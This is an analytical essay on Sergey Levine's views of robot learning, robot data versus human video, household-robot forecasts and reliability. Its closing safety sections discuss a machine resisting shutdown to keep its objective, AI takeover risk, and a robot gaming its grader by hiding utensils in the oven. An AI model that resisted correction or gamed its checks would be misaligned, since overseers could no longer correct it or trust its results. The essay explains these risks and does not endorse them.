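They then repeated the tests with models that had seen less varied robot data before this final training. Adding human recordings didn't help when the earlier data had none of the original variety of scenes and tasks, or only a quarter of it. At half the variety, the recordings still didn't help on the dresser task and may have made results worse. They clearly helped at three quarters and above, and helped more when the earlier training included other kinds of robots.

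Kareer and colleagues also mapped the model's internal representations in two dimensions. Without earlier robot training, human and robot images formed separate groups, which overlapped more as the robot data became more varied. This overlap is a plausible explanation for the better scores, but it still needs a direct test, because such maps can distort distances and the overlap could be a by-product of whatever improved the scores.

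The result fits Levine's advice but is in tension with the mechanism in *Sporks of AGI*. The essay predicts that better models will separate surrogate data from real data, but here the better-trained models brought them together. Perhaps a model can distinguish a hand from a gripper and still reuse what it has learned about eggs, especially if it has already done this across several robots. One reader of the essay had suggested something similar, that robotics lacked variety more than scale, since a language model handles many languages with shared representations. If that is right, the useful overlap can grow, and it depends heavily on what else the model has learned.

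Human recordings were nearly as useful as new data from the target robot for the egg and dresser tasks, but not for clearing the table. On that task, they led to a score of 25%, compared with 65% for the target robot's data, and helped about as much as recordings from a different robot. The people in the recordings repeated set tasks and kept their hands in view, so the results are little evidence of how well ordinary YouTube videos would work. The study also didn't include a test of the opposite order, with human video first.

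### Human video first

Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HumanScale*. They trained one copy of the video generator Wan 2.2 on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of robot data, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. In *Open-HumanWAM*, largely the same group repeated the comparison with tasks in a simulator.

| Measure, after 5,000 hours of each | Human video first | Robot data first |
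|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting robot movements, familiar tasks | 0.0067 | 0.0071 |
| Error in predicting robot movements, new tasks | 0.0204 | 0.0254 |
| Simulated success, unfamiliar scenes | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Simulated success, randomised scenes | 27.6% | 22.4% |

On new tasks, more robot data did not consistently reduce the error, while more human video did. In the simulator, 1,000 hours of human video worked better than 5,000 hours of robot data. This is a serious problem for the idea that robot data has to come first. The likely reason is that human video is more varied, since robot data mostly comes from a few laboratories. People also work faster, so a hundred hours of human video contained about 45,000 movement sequences, compared with about 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot data.

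The comparison may somewhat favor human video. Ma, Bi and colleagues kept the test tasks out of the robot data, but describe no such filter for the human video, which covers a huge range of everyday activities. They also didn't compare the two kinds of data on a physical robot. The most striking results in *HumanScale* compare training on human video with no such training, with success rates of 92.5% against 40% for familiar objects and 90% against 0% for new ones.

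That last comparison also supports Levine's argument. Wan had already learned to generate video, but when only robot demonstrations were added to its training, it failed every time the objects were new. Every model in the table also needed robot data eventually. When *Open-HumanWAM* added about 46,000 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, success on 20 real tasks rose from 20% to 30.5% without any further training on those tasks. Levine made a similar point to Automated in May 2026, saying that other data sources will take robots much further when researchers add them to models with plenty of real-world data.

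In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined what robots learn from human video. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from about 18 hours to about 1,850. Errors in predicting where a real robot's wrists should move fell by about a fifth, but errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. The robot had five-fingered hands, so the reader who expected human data to suit such hands was at best partly right. Yuan and colleagues suspect that human and robot bodies still differ too much and that human finger tracking is too inaccurate. The overlap that Levine described seems real, but for now it is greater for reaching than for handling objects.

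They also compared a vision-language-action model with one built on a video generator. After training on all the human video, the vision-language-action model succeeded in 43.8% of simulated kitchen tasks and the video-based model in 45.4%, a difference of about four trials in 240. This shows that a robot model can start from video prediction and do about as well, but not that video is the better foundation, because the video-based model started from a much larger network. LingBot-VA, another model built on this idea, also started from Wan 2.2 and trained on 20,000 hours of robot data. It first generates a video of what should happen next, then works out the movements to bring it about.

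### One model for physical and office work

Levine told Patel that a robot in a sense encompasses all of AI, so a truly general one could do a large part of what people do. Asked whether the best model for office work in ten years would also control robots, he said he hoped so, while calling himself "extremely biased". He also hoped that the robotics would make everything else better, partly because having a task brings focus and partly because people use their physical understanding to think about abstract things, as when they say that a company has momentum. According to the summary of his *Automated* interview, he said people may look back on this period as the moment when AI moved beyond internet data.

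The progress of models without robot experience makes such experience look less necessary. In 2026, these models proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Levine had called coding perhaps the pinnacle of abstract knowledge work. The models evidently got whatever understanding of the physical world these tasks require from text, images and practice on the tasks themselves.

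He could fairly answer that he had never predicted otherwise. He had reminded Patel of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find chess and calculus easier than picking things up. He hoped that robotics would improve a general model, which is compatible with the model already doing very well. The mathematics is harder to reconcile with *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, because a crude copy of human thinking shouldn't be able to prove what no human could. But language models now also learn by RL, and a proof checker can supply the reward as well as a robot's physical surroundings can, and far faster. This supports Levine's older view that machines should learn from the results of their own actions, but it weakens the case that they need bodies to do so.

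So far, most of the demonstrated benefit has gone from internet models to robots. In *Open X-Embodiment*, robots could do almost nothing unfamiliar without training on web data. Levine expects robotics to borrow more from internet models as it advances. He told *Automated* about a robot that washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, and put it away without washing it again. It had the motor skills to clean the plate but not the judgement to see that it needed cleaning. He said language-model agents have very similar problems. To test his hope, researchers would need to run the reverse experiment by training two copies of a language model, one with robot data and one without, and comparing them at office work.

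## His forecasts for general-purpose robots and his remarks on AI risk, 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Levine told Patel that his long-term aim is a household robot that can work for months from one set of instructions. For example, the owner might tell it to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturdays and check in every Monday about the shopping. Patel asked him for the years by which such a robot was 25%, 50% and 75% likely to exist.

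### From "single-digit years" to 2030

Levine said he thought less about when such a robot would be finished than about when the "flywheel" would start. A data flywheel is a loop in which working robots collect experience that improves the model, so that it can take on more work. He gave no percentiles, but he called a start within "single-digit years" very realistic and said he was really hoping for one or two. When Patel asked what would count as a start, Levine said a robot would have to do something people want done, well enough to do it for them for real.

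Patel then asked about a robot that could run his house as well as a human housekeeper. Levine expected people to widen a robot's responsibilities gradually, from making the coffee to running the coffee shop. When Patel pressed for a median, Levine said it was probably a single-digit number of years, if researchers were a bit lucky. Patel asked whether it was between five and ten, and Levine answered, "I think five is a good median."

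The 2030 date in the episode's summary comes from that exchange. Levine picked the lower end of a range that someone else had offered him, just after saying that the answer depended on unsolved research questions, so the date is best read as a rough guess. He also didn't accept Patel's inference that robots would then be able to do most blue-collar work. He said he wasn't prepared to estimate what share of all physical labour they could do, and that for some time a robot working with a person would do much better than either alone.

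In his interview on The Peterman Pod, which was online by late August 2026, he gave a similar forecast but no single date. He said robots doing structured jobs, with predictable tasks and perhaps trained people nearby, "might be happening now or next year". Less structured places such as homes might take a few more years, but probably not a decade. This is consistent with his earlier date of 2030, though "a few more years" is too vague to show whether he had changed it. He said dates were hard to give because roboticists are still working out what to scale up, whereas language model developers had reached a stage where they could predict the gains from a bigger model.

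Others in the industry are similarly vague. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, expects robotics to have its ChatGPT moment in two or three years, or in five to ten if things go badly, according to 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗* (2026).

### Which robots would start the flywheel

Deploying many robots isn't enough to start the loop. On The Peterman Pod, Levine gave the example of an arm that makes a million welds a month in a car factory. Its data would probably produce only a better welding robot, and the factory already has one that works. He said data is "more like an education program for your robot" than like oil or electricity, where only the quantity matters. In a structured job, the loop can start sooner but turns more slowly, because each day's work resembles the last. Homes offer far more variety, but a robot has to be much more capable and much safer before it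 can work in one.

He told Automated that the best jobs for learning are ones a robot can already do decently but still gets wrong in surprising ways. He borrowed the idea from child psychology, where the "zone of proximal development" covers tasks just beyond what a child can manage alone.

Patel objected that millions of people use language models, yet this hadn't taught the models to do every job in the economy. Levine replied that a flywheel of sorts already existed, since developers study how people use their models and change them accordingly. Automating it, he said, was difficult but not impossible. He saw a few practical reasons, but no deep one, why this would be easier for robots. People may never notice a chatbot's wrong answer, but a badly folded T-shirt is obvious, and the robot can try again. People working beside a robot also have a reason to help it. While working on π0.5,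 his team found that once the model was good enough, they could improve it by telling it what to do next, without steering the robot's arms.

So far, people do much of the flywheel's work by hand. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced that outside developers could train and run the company's models. It describes how the company's partners collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to demonstrate next.

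### Why not another fifteen years, as with self-driving cars?

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009, and Patel asked why household robots wouldn't take as long. Levine first answered that machine perception had improved enormously since 2009, when engineers could build a system that gave an excellent demonstration but failed to recognise what it saw elsewhere. He said this made 2025 a better year to start than 2009, but didn't make robotics easier than driving.

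His second answer was that a robot has more room for mistakes. Nobody would put a teenager in a car alone to learn to drive, but many parents would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised. A robot that fumbles a shirt and then fixes it has done the job and learned something. For mistakes too serious to make even once, he was counting on the common sense that language models now supply. On The Peterman Pod he added that the software on a robot running a foundation model is far simpler than what engineers built up over the years for self-driving cars.

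Levine also told Peterman that in the 1990s, engineers hoped to avoid the difficult parts of driving by putting magnetic sensors along highways. The approach failed because of the 1% of cases when somebody stepped into the road or there was rubbish in the way. Waymo made progress by taking on the messy streets of San Francisco directly. Levine concluded that a robot even slightly outside a fully structured factory will need to handle the whole problem. If so, it's not obvious why structured jobs should come years before homes, as he forecast. His best reply is probably his point about low-stakes mistakes, since a person can deal with the odd 1% when it means a dropped box and not a crash.

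### The price of an arm

When Levine started in robotics in 2014, he told Patel, he used a research robot called the PR2 that cost $400,000. He later bought arms for his Berkeley laboratory at $30,000 each, and those at Physical Intelligence cost about $3,000. The PR2 was a complete robot with two arms and a wheeled base, so the drop from $30,000 to $3,000 is a fairer comparison. He attributed the lower prices to larger production runs, better engineering and smarter software. A traditional factory arm must repeat movements very precisely, but an arm guided by a cheap camera can correct its errors as it works. He cares about price mainly because cheaper robots mean more robots, and so more data.

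Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, expects much smaller savings. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that machines that move real loads can't shrink the way electronics did. They are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. Levine has already seen a bigger drop, but partly because he uses arms that don't need a factory robot's precision. The price of a $3,000 arm that folds shirts is weak evidence of what a machine that can turn a mattress would cost.

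Robots are still too expensive for most jobs. *Physical AI* (Palihapitiya, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3% of US working time.

### From 95% to almost 100%

Peterman asked Levine what the reason would be if humanoid robots failed to arrive within ten years. Levine said it would most likely be reliability. Early chatbots were useful even though they were often wrong, because people could rephrase a question until they got a good answer. A robot is most valuable when nobody has to stand by and reword its instructions. He thinks RL can raise robots' reliability from 95% to nearly 100%, but he said this was "not yet a solved problem".

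Suppose a household robot does 100 separate jobs a day, such as putting away a plate or folding a shirt.

| Success rate per job | Failures per day | Failures in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 900 |
| 99% | 1 | 180 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 18 |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | about 2 |

With a 95% success rate, the robot in Levine's example would fail about 900 times over six months of unsupervised work. π∗0.6 succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the tasks it practised, which is impressive for a robot but could still mean nearly ten failures a day in the house in his example.

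If the robot noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its own failures, its owner would have to step in only about once every two days, even at a 95% success rate. But repairs can be harder than the original job. Levine told Automated about a robot that makes a good peanut butter sandwich nine times out of ten and drops it on the floor the tenth time. The robot then has to clean up, perhaps with a mop. Because almost anything can happen in a real kitchen, he considered handling such mistakes basically equivalent to the whole problem of AI.

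On The Peterman Pod, he named a milestone related to the same difficulty. He wants to see a robot go into a setting it wasn't trained for, do real work there and improve from its own experience until it is reliable enough to be useful, without getting stuck at about 50%. A second milestone would be a robot that uses common sense to recover from a situation it has never practised, as a driver slows down on seeing a fire engine and traffic cones. The process Physical Intelligence described in October 2026 doesn't meet the first milestone, because people supplied the new demonstrations at every round.

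### What robots were doing by December 2026

Levine's shorter forecast has arguably come true. In May 2026 he still told Automated that his company's deployments were experiments, such as assembling boxes for a chocolate factory across the street. By October, one of Physical Intelligence's listed partners was running a wheel loader on a commercial job in Utah, scooping material into a dump truck with nobody in the cab. Another had a robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of work with the company's models. These are jobs that people want done, but the announcement doesn't include success rates or how often a person had to help, so it's unclear how much of the work the robots do unaided.

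Dina reported in late October that Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet, according to Bloomberg's sources, while its rival Skild AI said its revenue had passed $100 million a year. Palihapitiya writes that Tesla has begun early production on a line designed to make a million humanoids a year, and that at full speed the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days. That comparison mostly reflects how few were sold in 2025, at most about 8,000.

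The "Robot Olympics" are a better test of what robots can do than sales are, because an outsider chose the tasks. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which set 15 household challenges across five events, with a bronze, silver and gold level in each event. A robot had to work autonomously, on unedited video, and take no more than ten times as long as Holson did. He estimated that robots were three to ten years away from completing the hardest laundry task, hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out.

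Three months later, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported gold-level results in three events and silver in the other two. Its robots went through a self-closing door, used a key and washed a greasy pan. Most tasks took less than nine hours of new data. The company also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the new data without any earlier robot training, and that model failed every task. The robots couldn't do the dress shirt task because the gripper didn't fit into the sleeve.

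Levine later told Automated that the model could "solve almost all of those tasks", but its average success rate was 52%, so "solve" overstates the result. The results show that a robot can learn a new skill quickly, which matters for the flywheel, but a robot that fails about half the time isn't close to running a house.

Holson drew a similar conclusion. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that the results had come far sooner than he expected, and he cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, which is still later than Levine's median. He warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the same robot fail, and that each step towards generalization seems to need about ten times as much data. He also found the history of self-driving cars less encouraging than Levine does, noting that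 Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

In April 2026, gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* reported that a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, had beaten Physical Intelligence's times on three of the tasks. Xingdong Era's robot peeled an orange with its hands, which Physical Intelligence had called impossible for its own gripper.

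In November, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into other teams after finding that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly. If that works beyond "some robotic tasks", household robots could arrive sooner than Levine expects, and they could have less need for a separate robotic foundation model than he has argued.

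### Brooks's case for slower progress

Brooks doubts that humanoids, which now attract most of the money, will ever become general-purpose robots. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that they won't learn to use their hands well despite investors' billions, in large part because human dexterity depends on touch, which video of people at work doesn't record. In his latest ten-year predictions, he says that the dexterity of deployable robots will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him calling humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

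After a humanoid robot beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, Levine told Scientific American that people wrongly assume from one good performance that a robot has a person's general competence.

Levine agrees with Brooks about demonstrations, though he doesn't mention Brooks to Patel or Peterman. He told Peterman that a backflip practised millions of times is easier than a dull chore with an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar room. He also keeps saying that robots shouldn't be "mechanical people". In a passage that New Savanna (2026) quotes, Brooks says that he is "not at all negative about a great future for robots", but that he objects to the idea that a human shape will make them useful.

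They disagree about how good a hand needs to be. Levine told Patel that he was looking for the "minimal package" and said the number of fingers was an open question. The Olympics give him some support. Holson had chosen tasks that he thought would need a sense of force or touch, but Physical Intelligence's robots managed many of them with cameras alone. A wrist camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model can estimate the force from that. A camera would probably be less help in finding keys at the bottom of a pocket.

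Both forecasts could be right. Robots might run most of a household with clumsy grippers in the early 2030s and still have hands far worse than a person's in 2036.

### Safety and jobs

Levine has said little about AI risk in his interviews. On The Robot Brains Podcast he talked about the danger of machines that are not intelligent enough, and several of his stories about robots illustrate it. In one, a robot put kitchen utensils in the oven, which could start a fire if somebody then switched the oven on. On The Peterman Pod he called safety one of the harder parts of robotics, but thought companies could begin with jobs and hardware that make accidents less serious. A robot's shape also affects its safety, and Holson prefers wheels to legs in the home because a humanoid that loses power falls over.

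Patel suggested to Levine that society should plan for the full automation of human work. Levine called this reasonable "at some level", but said that technology rarely develops as people expect and that how society gets there matters as much as the outcome. He recommended education as "the best buffer somebody has against the negative effects of change". Patel objected that what people learn in years of graduate school may be what is easiest to automate. Levine replied that the value of education lay less in facts than in the ability to pick up new skills. That ability helps someone whose job changes while other jobs remain, but Levine's reply doesn't answer Patel's question about what happens when machines can learn the new skills too.

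Peterman asked whether success would mean the end of human labour. Levine compared robots with computers, which didn't replace people's brains and ended up in pockets and refrigerators. He added that the software engineers he knew mostly found coding agents empowering, though he said it remained to be seen how things would turn out. But he had just told Peterman, in discussing reliability, that a robot's full value comes when it works without a person attending to every task, and employers who get that value will need fewer people to oversee the work.

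### Deploying, watching and adjusting

Peterman also asked what Levine's company would do if it suddenly had an extraordinarily capable model. Levine said he had no very satisfying answer, but noted that people had worked on AI safety for a long time, including his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell. He said that AI limited to computers already causes so much concern that there will be "strictly more concerns and issues" with AI that can do everything people do in the physical world. His company's approach is to put systems into use, see what goes right and wrong, and adjust. He argued that the important problems depend partly on how society reacts, which nobody can predict.

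This is sensible for a robot that folds laundry, because the harm is small and easy to see, and someone can switch the robot off. But Levine had told Patel that drivers can't learn by making mistakes and correcting them, because the mistakes are too serious. Some failures of very capable AI might also be too serious to learn from, and he didn't tell Peterman how his company would recognise when failures could be that serious or what it would do then.

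Russell's best-known argument is that correction might fail because a machine pursuing a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As he pointed out in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If people have specified the objective slightly wrongly, a capable enough machine would resist the adjustment that Levine is relying on. Russell proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction.

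Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, worries that people might not notice the failure in time. In November 2026, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

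This also applies to robots that learn by RL. If the person scoring a robot looks only at the kitchen counter, the robot can get full marks by hiding the utensils in the oven, and more practice makes it better at hiding them. Someone will eventually find the utensils, but watching and adjusting gets much harder with a system that has learned what its graders check, and a flywheel could spread the behavior to every robot that runs the same model. Christiano's three years would end in late 2029, before Levine's median date for a household robot, so the takeover Christiano fears could come before robots can do housework.
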